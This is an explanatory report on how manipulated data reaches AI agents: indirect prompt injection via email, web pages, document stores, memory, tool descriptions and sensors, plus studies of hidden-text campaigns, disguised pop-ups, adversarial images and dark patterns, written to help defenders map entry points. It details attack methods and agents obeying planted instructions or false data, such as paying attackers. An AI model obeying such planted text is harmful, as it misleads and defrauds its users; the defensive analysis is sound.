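# Where manipulated data enters an AI agent, and whether defenses built for one entry point protect the others

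## How outside data reaches an agent's decisions

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It searches a mailbox, opens a web page or edits a file, reads the result, and chooses what to do next until it has completed its task. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the tool calls the model writes, and returns the results. Organizations now use such agents in high-stakes settings to process emails, documents and code repositories (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Strangers write much of that material, and any of them can use it to try to steer the agent without touching the model, the harness or the user's computer.

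Anyone defending an agent therefore needs to know its entry points, the channels through which data from sources other than the user and the developer gets into the model's input. A protection built for email may or may not work for web pages or sensor readings. Following a single task from start to finish helps show why.

### One run of an agent

An AI office assistant might have access to a company's mailbox and bank account. An employee asks it to pay the invoice that a printing firm sent that morning. The harness first puts together a text containing the developer's standing instructions (the system message), a description of each tool and how to call it, and the employee's request. The model reads this text and writes a little reasoning, followed by a tool call that searches the mailbox for the printing firm's name.

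The model cannot open a mailbox itself. The harness recognizes the call, runs the search, and adds the email it finds to the end of the text. The model then reads the whole text again, from the system message to the last line of the email, and writes a payment step with an amount and account number copied from the email. The harness sends the payment and adds the bank's confirmation. The model reads everything once more and tells the employee that it has paid the bill.

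*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes this cycle of thought, action and observation as typical of agents. Some agents also fetch documents from a database before they reason, and *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes that step in its six-step version of the cycle.

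The growing text is called the context, which is the single sequence of text and images that the model reads before each step. The harness inserts a marker before each part to label its role, such as "system", "user" or, for the printing firm's email, "tool". Only these labels separate the employee's order from the email. Hofer and colleagues explain that nothing in the model's architecture keeps the parts apart, and the same attention mechanism processes all of them. Wang and colleagues contrast this with conventional programs, which have isolated interfaces for different kinds of input.

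In the notation of Hofer and colleagues, the context is *x = C(x_fixed, x_adv)*. Here *x_fixed* is the system message, the user's request and the tool definitions, *x_adv* is whatever the attacker wrote, and *C* is the function that embeds the attacker's words in an email or a document inside the context. The model then assigns a probability *P(y | x)* to each possible output *y*. Because the model receives only *x*, the boundary between the two parts is preserved only to the extent that markers inside *x* convey it.

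Developers train models to give text under the "tool" label less authority than text under "user" or "system", and this training has a clear effect in tests. But a label is still only text in the sequence, and the model's learned response to it can fail on inputs unlike those it trained on.

### Indirect prompt injection

Early prompt injection mostly came from users, who typed text that got around a chatbot's restrictions or exposed the developer's hidden instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues studied what happens when someone other than the user supplies the text. They tested Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant, along with code-completion engines and applications they had built on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and they found that instructions on that page affected the model even when a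 human visitor could not see them. An attacker could leave text where a search would retrieve it, or send it directly by email.

They named the attack indirect prompt injection, which is still the term for placing instructions in content that an agent will read while doing someone else's task. Their experiments targeted systems that are now several generations old, so the attacks' success doesn't show how a current model would respond. Their diagnosis that retrieval "blurs the line" between data and instructions has lasted.

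In an indirect injection, the user is the victim. People often confuse this attack with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get prohibited content out of a model. The attacker in an indirect injection usually wants an action that the agent is allowed to perform on other occasions, such as sending an email or making a payment, so a model that refuses every forbidden request could still carry out the attacker's request.

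Tools have also made failures more harmful. An attacker who misled a search assistant usually produced a bad answer, which the user could doubt. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, warned that an injection can now set off a chain of real actions (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### Planted instructions and false data

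In the office assistant example, an attacker who can get one email into the mailbox can choose between two quite different emails.

The first looks like an invoice but includes a passage telling the agent to make a second payment to an account the attacker controls. The agent makes this payment as well as the one the employee requested. The passage is a planted instruction, meaning attacker text that works because the agent obeys it.

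The second is an invoice for the right job and the right amount. It contains no instructions for the assistant, and only the account number is wrong. The assistant does what the employee asked, for the reason the employee intended, but the money goes to a thief. This is false data, which works because the agent accepts it as true. Other examples are a wrong price on a web page and a wrong temperature from a sensor.

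A defense against the first email can look for orders in text returned by a tool, where they don't belong. A developer can train the model to disregard such orders, or use a guard model (a separate classifier that screens emails before the agent reads them) to flag them. Neither measure helps with the second email, because an honest printing firm might write every sentence in it. The email is fraudulent because a number in it doesn't match the facts. To catch it, somebody has to compare the number with a supplier record, establish who sent the message, or telephone the printer.

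The agent also can't protect itself by ignoring the email, since the employee asked it to pay what the email says. Wang and colleagues call a task context-dependent when the agent is allowed to let what it observes determine what it does. They found that existing benchmarks mostly use tasks that the user's prompt specifies completely instead. Those benchmarks overrate defenses that suppress what the agent reads, because the agent loses little by ignoring it on such tasks. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark with five kinds of context-dependent task and tested eight defenses on it. None combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay.

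Their examples also show that the two classes are harder to separate than the pair of invoices suggests. In some context-dependent tasks, the agent has to follow a configuration file or choose its next step based on what it finds. An employee who says "set this up the way the project's instructions describe" has authorized the agent to follow instructions in a document. In that case, "ignore all instructions in tool output" is the wrong rule, and the defender has to determine whose document it is and how far the authorization extends.

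Greshake and colleagues listed manipulated content, including false summaries and hidden sources, among the dangers they foresaw. In their account, the manipulation starts with an injected instruction that tells the model to mislead its user. But an attacker can also write something untrue and wait for the agent to read it. This requires no injection, so a defense against injection does not necessarily stop it.

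### The confused deputy

Computer security researchers called the underlying failure the "confused deputy" problem decades before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, in a system directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it a license to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had a license to write to that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

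The compiler and the operating system both worked as designed. The compiler wrote where its user told it to, and the operating system honored a valid license. Hardy blamed the fact that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its owner, and no way to specify which one applied to a given file. Checking for forbidden names would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there might be legitimate. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon proved to need more than two.

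Hardy preferred the capability solution. A capability is a token that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The owner gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user gives it one for the debugging file. The compiler uses the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file has no capability for that file and so can't give one to the compiler.

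The office assistant is a deputy in the same position. It holds the employee's authority over the mailbox and the bank account but acts partly on text written by strangers, so an attacker needs no password. Hofer and colleagues observe that the context typically already contains the tool-calling conventions and other details, so the attacker may not have to describe the system either.

In Hardy's story, the Tymshare user supplied a file name where the program expected one and planted no instruction. The incident is therefore closer to the invoice with the changed account number than to the one with the hidden order. The term "confused deputy" covers both kinds of manipulation, while "injection" covers only the hidden order. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, formally defined freedom from confused deputy attacks and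 related it to information-flow integrity, which concerns what untrusted data may influence.

### Why the database remedy does not transfer

Many engineers first compare manipulated data in an agent's input to SQL injection. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and for years careless websites built their queries by pasting a visitor's text into the middle of a command. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could change what the command did. Parameterized queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately as the value for the blank, so the database engine never interprets the text as part of the command.

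In December 2025 the UK National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C warned against treating the two attacks alike. He or she argued that the cure for SQL injection works because a database engine treats instructions and data as different kinds of thing. A language model doesn't make this distinction. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens so far. Detecting injections, training models to prioritize real instructions, and marking off the data in a prompt are all attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. David C recommended thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, as Tymshare's did, but they can only make attacks on a language model less likely and limit the damage, mainly through ordinary deterministic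 checks outside the model. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

The argument shows that a model's architecture provides no guarantee against prompt injection, but not that the failure rate must stay high. David C writes only that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterized queries mitigated SQL injection. Training can make failures rare, but that is weaker protection than a parameterized query gives, because an attacker chooses the input and can try again.

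A second, less discussed problem with the comparison is that parameterized queries never protected against false data. A database that perfectly separates commands from values will still store a fraudulent account number just as it would a genuine one. If someone invented an exact equivalent for language models, it would stop the first invoice but not the second.

### The position in late 2026

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach a stated goal, and it means little without the goal and the number of attempts. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defense.

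The setting can affect whether prompt injection succeeds as much as the model does. VentureBeat reported that prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

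Newer models resist indirect injections far better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the share of these attacks the model resisted in the company's internal tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means failures fell from almost 4 in 100 to about 1 in 500. The security firm Gray Swan also tested the model, with safeguards on, against 1,810 curated attacks in coding, tool-use and computer-use scenarios, where the attackers' goals included stealing data and making unauthorized payments. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining risk is still a concern for anyone whose agent can move money, because an attacker can send fifteen emails for almost nothing.

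Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 show a similar gap between settings. The Decoder reported that attackers never succeeded across 129 browser test scenarios, but had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on a more general Gray Swan test. A defender who saw only the browser result would have overestimated how well the same model resists attacks elsewhere.

All of these figures cover only planted instructions, so they would not include an agent that paid the printing firm's invoice into the wrong account.

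## Listing the entry points and who can write to each

A defender starts by listing the channels through which outside data reaches the agent and who can write to each, because a test result for a channel such as a browser only helps if the agent has that channel. The list has to come from the agent's configuration, because the context doesn't contain it. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) that in agents that operate a screen, screenshots, page contents, downloaded files and tool output all enter one context with no record of origin.

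### Five facts about each channel

The most important thing to know about a channel is who can write to it, because any of them could be an attacker. *SoK* (2026), a review of the attack surface of agents, says developers should treat web pages, uploaded documents and emails as hostile but can place more trust in vetted document stores with access controls. That trust depends on the vetting. If staff add suppliers' manuals to a store without reading them, every supplier can write to the store, regardless of the access list.

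Attackers rarely need special access to the model. Shahriar and colleagues found 77 attack papers that state what access the attacker has. In 51.9% of them, the attacker can only send queries and see the outputs, and in another 27.3%, the attacker has no access to the model at all. The researchers add that such attacks are the easiest to study, which inflates their share.

The role is the label that the harness puts on content. A model has learned to decide how much authority text has from this label, not from where the text came from, so a harness can accidentally give text more authority than its source should have. In some agents, for example, a planning component rephrases the user's request as a goal and puts it in the system message, where the model treats it as if the developer had written it.

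Shahriar and colleagues cite an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who gave malicious requests to GPT-4o. The model refused every request when it ran alone. When the request was in the system message, it clearly refused 93.3%, and the rate fell to 53.3% once the agent also worked in several steps and received a running record of events. When the researchers left the request in the user's part of the input, every jailbreak failed, even with the other components in place. The attacker was the user and the model is now old, but a harness can also place a stranger's text in the system message. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent source code, puts a checkpoint at the code that builds the prompt and another at the code that writes memory, to check whether the text is safe to place in trusted instructions.

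A channel's form is text, image or signal (a measured value such as a temperature). Form limits which defenses can examine the content. A text filter can't read an instruction hidden in the pixels of a screenshot, and a guard model that looks for instructions won't find any in a temperature reading of 31.5.

How long an attack can persist depends partly on the agent's memory. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents with no memory, agents that remember within one session, and agents that remember across sessions. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, provides a practical test of persistence, which is whether harm occurs after the attacker has stopped supplying input.

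OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a case in which role and persistence together increased the risk. Cisco researchers found that content from a code repository could reach the persistent memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during a routine installation that the developer had approved. Claude Code put user memories in its system prompt, so the content could carry high authority in later sessions and other projects. Version 2.1.50 removed user memories from the system prompt.

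Finally, the defender records what receives the content next. The model always does, and a tool, a document store, another agent or a person may receive it afterwards. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources and repeatedly found that insertion, when the attacker's content goes in, was separate from activation, when it takes effect. The two can happen weeks apart and in different components.

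### A map for one assistant

Suppose the office assistant that paid the printing firm also looks after the building. It handles the company mailbox, opens suppliers' websites in a browser, searches a store of contracts and equipment manuals, and reads a temperature sensor in the server room. It also exchanges messages with a second agent, which the maintenance contractor runs to schedule repairs.

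The map has seven rows, though the developer may count only these five connections. The other two rows are the tool descriptions, which the assistant reads before every task, and the notes it keeps from one task to the next.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | Role | Form | Does it persist? | What reads it next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who has the address | Tool output | Text, attached images | Yes, until someone deletes it | The model; the payment tool; the document store, if the assistant files an attachment |
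| Web pages | The site's owner, its advertisers, anyone who can post there | Tool output | Text, screenshots | Not in the assistant, unless it takes notes | The model; the notes |
| Document store | Staff, and the authors of outside documents that staff or the assistant file | Tool output | Text, scanned pages | Yes | The search index, then the model in any later task |
| Temperature sensor | The installer, anyone on its network, anyone who can physically reach it | Tool output | Signal | Yes, in a log | The model; the cooling controls; the second agent |
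| Second agent | The contractor, and anyone who can write to what that agent reads | User message | Text | Yes, in the message history | The model; the notes |
| Tool descriptions | The developer, and outside suppliers of tools | System message | Text | Yes, though an update can change them | The model, before any call |
| Notes | The assistant, and indirectly anyone whose content it notes down | System message | Text | Yes, across tasks | The model, at the start of each task |

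This harness assigns two roles that should worry the defender. It labels the second agent's messages "user", so the contractor's agent has the same authority as the employee. It also puts the notes in the system message, as Claude Code once did. The developer chose both labels and can change them without retraining the model.

The list of writers takes more than one pass. The defender first writes down everyone who can write to a channel directly. Then, wherever the assistant copies content from one channel into another, the defender adds the source's writers to the destination's, and repeats this until no row gains a name. If *D(c)* is the set of direct writers to channel *c*, the full set is the smallest one that satisfies

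*W(c) = D(c) ∪ W(c₁) ∪ W(c₂) ∪ …*

with one term for each channel whose content the assistant copies into *c*.

In the example, only the assistant writes directly to the notes. But it takes notes on web pages, and some of those pages accept comments from anyone, so anyone can indirectly write to the notes. Strangers can likewise add to the document store by emailing an attachment. As in Hardy's confused deputy problem, the assistant files the attachment under its own authorized account, so the sender doesn't appear in the store's access log.

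The sensor is also an entry point, though it is easy to overlook because nobody can write text to it. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) includes sensor readings among the observations an attacker can manipulate, along with web content, files and interface elements. A false reading could shut down the cooling without any instruction appearing in the context.

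### What the published classifications sort by

A defender can't copy these rows from a published list because the lists were written to answer different questions, as the following case shows. A stranger emails the assistant an equipment manual containing a planted instruction. The assistant files the manual, retrieves it weeks later during a repair job, and pays the stranger.

Shahriar and colleagues sort attacks by eight entry points: the user's query, the system prompt, retrieved documents, environment observations, tool responses, messages between agents, persistent memory and reflection output. Environment observations include the structure of a web page, a screenshot or the state of a file system. Reflection output is the agent's own intermediate reasoning when it comes back as input. The manual is a retrieved document in this scheme, or a tool response if we count from when the assistant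 opened the email.

*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, March 2026) instead classifies attacks by the part of the agent they target. Its six classes cover attacks on perception, reasoning, memory and learning, action, the dynamics of many agents together, and the human overseer. The manual could fit three of these. It attacks perception if a human reader can't see the instruction, memory because it sits in the store, and action because the instruction is to make a payment. Franklin and colleagues accept that their classes may overlap. They also include attacks that use the agent to mislead its human supervisor, which a list of channels leaves out.

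*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) mostly lists what goes wrong. Its categories include goal hijack, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, and cascading failures, and most come with an example incident. The manual would count as goal hijack and as memory and context poisoning, and perhaps as tool misuse too. Few of the ten categories name a channel, so the list is better for checking that a map covers every kind of damage than for finding the entry points to put in it.

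Baek and colleagues describe each threat as *T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩*, where *S* is the affected surface, *B* the boundary through which the compromise enters or spreads, *P* the security property it violates, and *A* the agent architectures in which researchers have tested it. Each element can have several labels. They used this scheme to sort the threats they found in 66 studies into 32 families.

The extra positions help distinguish attacks that look alike. In AgentDojo, a benchmark, planted instructions arrive in tool output. In an attack called AiTM, the attacker rewrites messages between agents. Both affect the agent's reasoning, so a list of affected components would group them together, even though a filter on tool output would not check AiTM messages. Baek and colleagues state that their labels don't encode a sequence, so the labels for the manual would not show that it went from the mailbox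 to the store and only then to a payment. A defender needs the last column of the map to see that order.

### Where the classifications disagree

The sources disagree most clearly about whether memory is an entry point. Shahriar and colleagues count it as one. Baek and colleagues treat it as a surface that an attack affects, and they list the environment and tools as the boundaries that memory poisoning crosses. In MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the entry *AI Agent Context Poisoning* also treats memory as a destination, since it describes attackers who prompt a model to add something to its memory. Kim and colleagues assign memory poisoning to an internal adversary who already has access to the agent's components, and they call this kind of adversary severe but less practical.

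That last placement is hard to reconcile with the attacks that Shahriar and colleagues collected. In one, MINJA, the attacker has no permission to write to memory but sends ordinary queries that get the agent to store malicious records. Only 2.3% of the threat papers in their survey assume memory-write access. A defender who listed only insiders in the notes row would miss most of the people who can write there.

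Truong-Le and colleagues have a more usable rule, which classes an attack as memory poisoning only if it cannot work without corrupting the stored state. An attack that merely uses memory to deliver an instruction doesn't count. On the map, the notes are a destination in the task that writes them and an entry point in every task that reads them, so they need their own row. The defender has to use the other rows to work out who can write to the notes.

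Sources also disagree on whether memory and retrieved documents are separate entry points. Shahriar and colleagues separate them, while Franklin and colleagues put both in one class. OWASP also combines them, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. There is a case for combining them, because in both, software searches a store and inserts what it finds into the context. But different parties write to them. A company can control who files documents, whereas the agent writes its own notes, and limiting its permissions doesn't stop it from recording something false.

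Tool descriptions raise a similar problem. Shahriar and colleagues discuss poisoned descriptions under tool responses, while Kim and colleagues and Baek and colleagues list the two separately. A defender should treat descriptions and responses as separate entry points, because the model reads descriptions before it calls any tool, and a check that runs on tool results doesn't cover them.

Some lists separate planted instructions from false data. Kim and colleagues list malicious data injection alongside indirect prompt injection. One of their examples is an attacker-supplied value for a financial parameter, and the wrong account number on the printing firm's invoice was such a value. Franklin and colleagues similarly separate hidden commands from content that distorts reasoning without giving any order. Shahriar and colleagues' eight entry points are not divided this way, since several of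 them can carry either kind. So for each row, the defender has to consider both the instructions and the false data that a writer could plant.

### Which channels researchers have attacked and tested

Shahriar and colleagues could identify a channel in 74 attack papers, some of which use more than one. The user's query or the system prompt is a channel in 56.8% of these papers. Tool responses appear in 24, environment observations in 20, retrieved documents in 17, messages between agents in 5 and reflection output in none. Shahriar and colleagues say the user's query is the most common channel partly because researchers can test it without tools, memory or a second agent.

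These counts are a rough measure of attacks by outsiders. The discussion of tool responses also covers attacks on tool descriptions. The examples for environment observations include BrowserART, a benchmark in which the harmful request comes from the user and no outsider has altered a page. There is no separate count for sensors.

Benchmarks cover the entry points even less evenly. Of 25 benchmark papers, 14 test tool responses and 9 test the user's query. One tests persistent memory, and none tests messages between agents or reflection output. The reason is partly technical, since a benchmark that clears the context between tasks can't detect memory poisoning. A good result on a typical benchmark is therefore some evidence about attacks through the assistant's email, but hardly any about attacks through its notes or the contractor's agent.

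*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that defenses also cluster around the attacks that researchers have studied, leaving less-studied attacks with few or no defenses. A channel may have few published attacks only because few people have looked for them. Of the 22 attack studies that Baek and colleagues examined closely, 16 used a single agent.

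### The entry point and the place where the failure appears

Shahriar and colleagues also divide an agent's work into eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation (reading the result of an action) and reflection. For each of 78 attack papers, they recorded the stages at which the failure appears. It appears at reasoning in 54 papers, action selection in 41, execution in 9, planning in 7, perception in 6, and observation and retrieval in 5 each. They recorded no failures at reflection.

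Manipulated data often enters an agent at one stage and causes a failure at another. Tool output enters at observation, but few failures appear there. For example, an assistant may read an email accurately and then go wrong when it decides what the email requires. The gap is wider with memory poisoning, which enters through a query or a write to memory, shows up at retrieval, and influences which action the agent chooses some turns later. Failures are concentrated in reasoning and choice of action partly because of how the scheme classifies them, since almost anything that changes an agent's behavior has to pass through one of those stages. The concentration still matters for deciding where a defense should go.

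A defense at an entry point can take into account where content came from, but it covers only that entry point. A guard model on the mailbox would screen the stranger's manual once, when it arrived. If the guard model missed the instruction, the agent would later retrieve the manual from the document store as one of the company's own documents, and the guard model would not screen it again.

A defense at action selection covers more entry points. If the harness allows payments only to accounts on a supplier list, the rule applies whether the account number came from an email, a web page or the notes, and whether the attacker used a planted instruction or false data. But the rule protects only the actions it was written for, so it wouldn't stop a misleading report to the facilities manager. It also can't take into account where the account number came from unless the harness has recorded the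 source.

Shahriar and colleagues found that 72 of 92 defense papers place their main defense before the model starts to reason, and 20 place it after. They assigned each paper a single position, so the figures don't show how many papers use both. Evidence that a given defense stops a given attack is limited. Truong-Le and colleagues collected 660 pairs in which a source links a safeguard to an attack, and researchers had directly assessed only 278 of them.

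One way to narrow the gap is to check content at each point where it reaches a model. *ChannelGuard* (2026) does this for multi-agent systems, with separate checks on the user's input, tool results, memory and messages to worker agents. According to the paper, most existing input defenses operate only at the user's input. The memory check runs when an agent reads the memory, so it re-examines text that slipped in weeks earlier. But the checks score each sentence by its similarity to a list of attack phrases, and a false reading from the server room would not resemble any of them.

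## Checking what the agent observes: web pages, screens, cameras and sensors

A check can only examine the version of the content it receives. The office assistant's browser may turn a supplier's website into text, an image or both, and the server-room sensor turns a temperature into a number. The defender therefore has to find out exactly what the harness gives the model for each channel. Shahriar and colleagues found that work on agent security covers text and code better than images.

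### One page, several versions

A browser receives a web page as source code and uses it to build the document object model (DOM), a tree of every element on the page, which scripts can keep changing. It also derives an accessibility tree, which lists the role and label of each element for the screen readers that blind people use. Finally, it draws the rendered page, the only version most people look at.

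Some browser agents read a web page as structured text, such as the DOM or the accessibility tree, some look at screenshots, and some use both (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Atomicity for Agents*). An agent can therefore read things that its user can't see, and miss things that the user can see.

| Content on the page | A person looking at it | An agent that reads page text | An agent that looks at screenshots |
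|---|---|---|---|
| Text that the page's styling moves off the screen | Misses it | Usually reads it | Misses it |
| Metadata meant for search engines | Misses it | Reads it if the harness passes it on | Misses it |
| An image's alternative text, meant for screen readers | Usually misses it | Reads it | Misses it |
| Words inside an image | Reads them | Misses them unless software transcribes the image | Reads them |
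| Very faint text | Easily misses it | Reads it if it is ordinary page text | May read it |
| The web address behind a button | Sees it at most when hovering | Sees it if the harness includes it | Misses it |

An attack can reach an agent through two versions of the same screen at once. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) tested agents that received both a screenshot and an accessibility tree. When both contained the attack text, GPT-4 Turbo clicked the pop-up at 91.8% of the steps where one was present. When the picture stayed but its alternative text was empty, the rate fell to 68.1%. A filter that cleaned only the accessibility tree would not have prevented most of these clicks.

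Images can also change before they reach the model. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which instructions became visible only after software shrank an image. It cites another in which the AI browser Comet processed screenshots containing text too faint for a person to notice easily. If a harness resizes images, a check on the original examines a different picture from the one the model gets, so the check should run on the final input.

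### Hidden text on the live web

Criminals have begun to use these differences. Mascellino (2026) reported in July, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, that the security company Zscaler had documented two live campaigns. In both, the attackers raised their sites' search rankings so that agents would find them. They hid instructions from people, either in off-screen text or in metadata that software reads.

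One site imitated the documentation of a programming library. Its text told coding agents that they needed a $3 license key to fix an error, and directed the payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler tested its own agent on the site with 26 language models, and four made the payment. The other site imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, and included hidden text that presented the site as the authoritative one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated it as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real DeBank. When Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison, no model rated the fake one as legitimate.

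A finding like this proves that someone has published an attack and shows what it looks like. It doesn't show how many agents visited the page or whether any of them paid outside Zscaler's sandbox, and two campaigns are too few to show how common such pages are. A larger scan would still miss some attacks. A search for hidden or prompt-like text would miss a false price, an altered picture or an ordinary-looking button that leads to a malicious site, and a site can show a scanner one page and an agent another. The search could also count researchers' test pages and jokes as attacks.

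### Pop-ups

In their main experiment, Zhang, Yu and Yang gave agents 50 easy desktop tasks and 72 easy web tasks, and inserted a clickable pop-up whenever the screen had room for one. The agents ran on five 2024 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, they clicked the pop-up at 86% of the steps where one was present. The test software did not act on these clicks, so they had no further effect.

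By default, the attacker in this experiment also knew the user's request and could mention it in the pop-up. When the attacker had to guess the request from what was on the screen, the click rate fell from 93.3% to 53.9% for GPT-4 Turbo on desktop screenshots, and from 62.1% to 8.0% for GPT-4o on web tasks. The 86% therefore applies to an unusually well-informed attacker. Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups reduced the rate by at most a quarter.

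Newer models resist pop-ups with openly malicious text much better. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) reran pages from VPI-Bench, a public benchmark of visual attacks, on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet had carried out the attacker's goal in 51% to 100% of cases, depending on the platform. The newer models took a step toward that goal in 1 of 30 runs with pop-ups and in 5 of 20 runs with malicious emails or chat messages. In most of those cases, the agent tried to open an outside site, but a real login page stopped it. Saban points out that an attacker could put up a fake login page instead.

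These samples are so small that one failure in 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%, and Saban warns against citing the benchmark as evidence that current agents are safe. In a larger set of browser tests with handwritten attacks, the same two models failed in none of 140 runs. Sonnet 4.6 resisted even when its system prompt encouraged it to follow notices on the page, so its resistance seems to come from training rather than the prompt. But both models often followed malicious instructions in files that a coding agent loads. The most effective handwritten attack through these files succeeded in all 40 attempts on Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4.

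Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested pop-ups that looked like routine requests to pass a security check, sign in or grant a permission, with nothing suspicious in their wording. The button linked to a harmful address, which appeared in the page's source code but not in the screenshot. A click could download a file, or lead to a page where the agent typed in a password or approved access. The researchers combined ten websites, six pop-up notices and these three outcomes into 180 pages for each of two kinds of agent, and ran each page three times.

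Without a defense, agents built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, completed the attacker's goal in 92.0% of runs when they had only screenshots. The rate was 89.3% when they also received a list of the page's buttons and fields, which gave roles and labels but not destinations. Three of the detectors raised no alarm on any of the pages, although several defenses had stopped almost every pop-up with openly malicious text. An honest website could display the same words as these pages, so a text filter can't tell the two apart without a check of where the button leads.

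The results for strong and weak models aren't directly comparable, because Saban tested leading models on openly malicious pop-ups, while Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested smaller open models on disguised ones. Neither the 1-in-30 result nor the 92% shows how a leading model would respond to disguised pop-ups.

### Altered images

Some attacks on screens contain no words. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) describes an attack that replaces only one picture on a page. Each color value in the new picture differs from the original by at most 16 on a scale of 255. The researchers adjusted the picture until a model, when explaining its choice, named the attacker's item as the best match for the user's request. They then tested the picture on other tasks without changing it further. In the terms used so far, the picture is false data in pixels,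 and software that transcribes text from images would find nothing in it.

An attacker can manipulate an agent without owning the page it views. In *MIRAGE* (2026), the attacker controls only a limited area, such as an advertising slot. *AgentHijack* (2026) likewise allows the attacker one visible image region, but counts an attack as successful only if the computer ends up in the state the attacker wanted, for example with a changed configuration file or a stopped service. This test is stricter than counting clicks because the model has to misread the image and write a harmful action, and the harness then has to parse and run it.

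Such pictures take more work to make than a pop-up. Zhang, Yu and Yang noted in 2024 that the pictures needed thousands of optimization steps and transferred less well to closed commercial models. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues add that many of these methods require either the model's weights or a substitute model to practice on. An agent built on a public model is easier to prepare an attack against, because the attacker can download the same weights.

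A phone study, also called *MIRAGE* (2026), gives little support for the idea that defenders can catch manipulated screens because they look odd. It placed attacks in content that users could have posted in ten apps, and tested five agents. All five were vulnerable, and how realistic a screen looked did not predict whether the attack succeeded. However, the study had no comparison with clean screens, so some of the wrong actions may have been ordinary mistakes.

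### Dark patterns

A website can also mislead an agent even if no intruder has tampered with it. Agents now encounter dark patterns, which are page designs that companies built to steer people toward what the site's owner wants. Examples include a preselected delivery upgrade and a subscription that is easy to start but hard to cancel.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2026) tested agents on 600 generated tasks and 100 tasks on saved copies of real websites. Every task could be completed without falling for the dark pattern. For instance, an agent asked to buy flowers failed if it also bought a vase that the site had added to the basket. Six agents, built on models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each attempted every task ten times. The study also recruited 200 people without telling them about the dark patterns.

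The dark patterns worked on the agents in 59.6% to 78.5% of the generated tasks and 55.0% to 71.4% of the real-site tasks, compared with 31.0% and 33.4% for people. When the dark patterns were removed from the generated pages, the agents completed almost every task and never ended up with the unwanted result, so the dark patterns caused that result. Obstruction, which puts obstacles in front of the choice the user wants, worked on agents in at least 85.7% of tasks and on people in 44.0%. False signs of popularity worked on every agent in at least 60% of tasks and on people in 17.7%.

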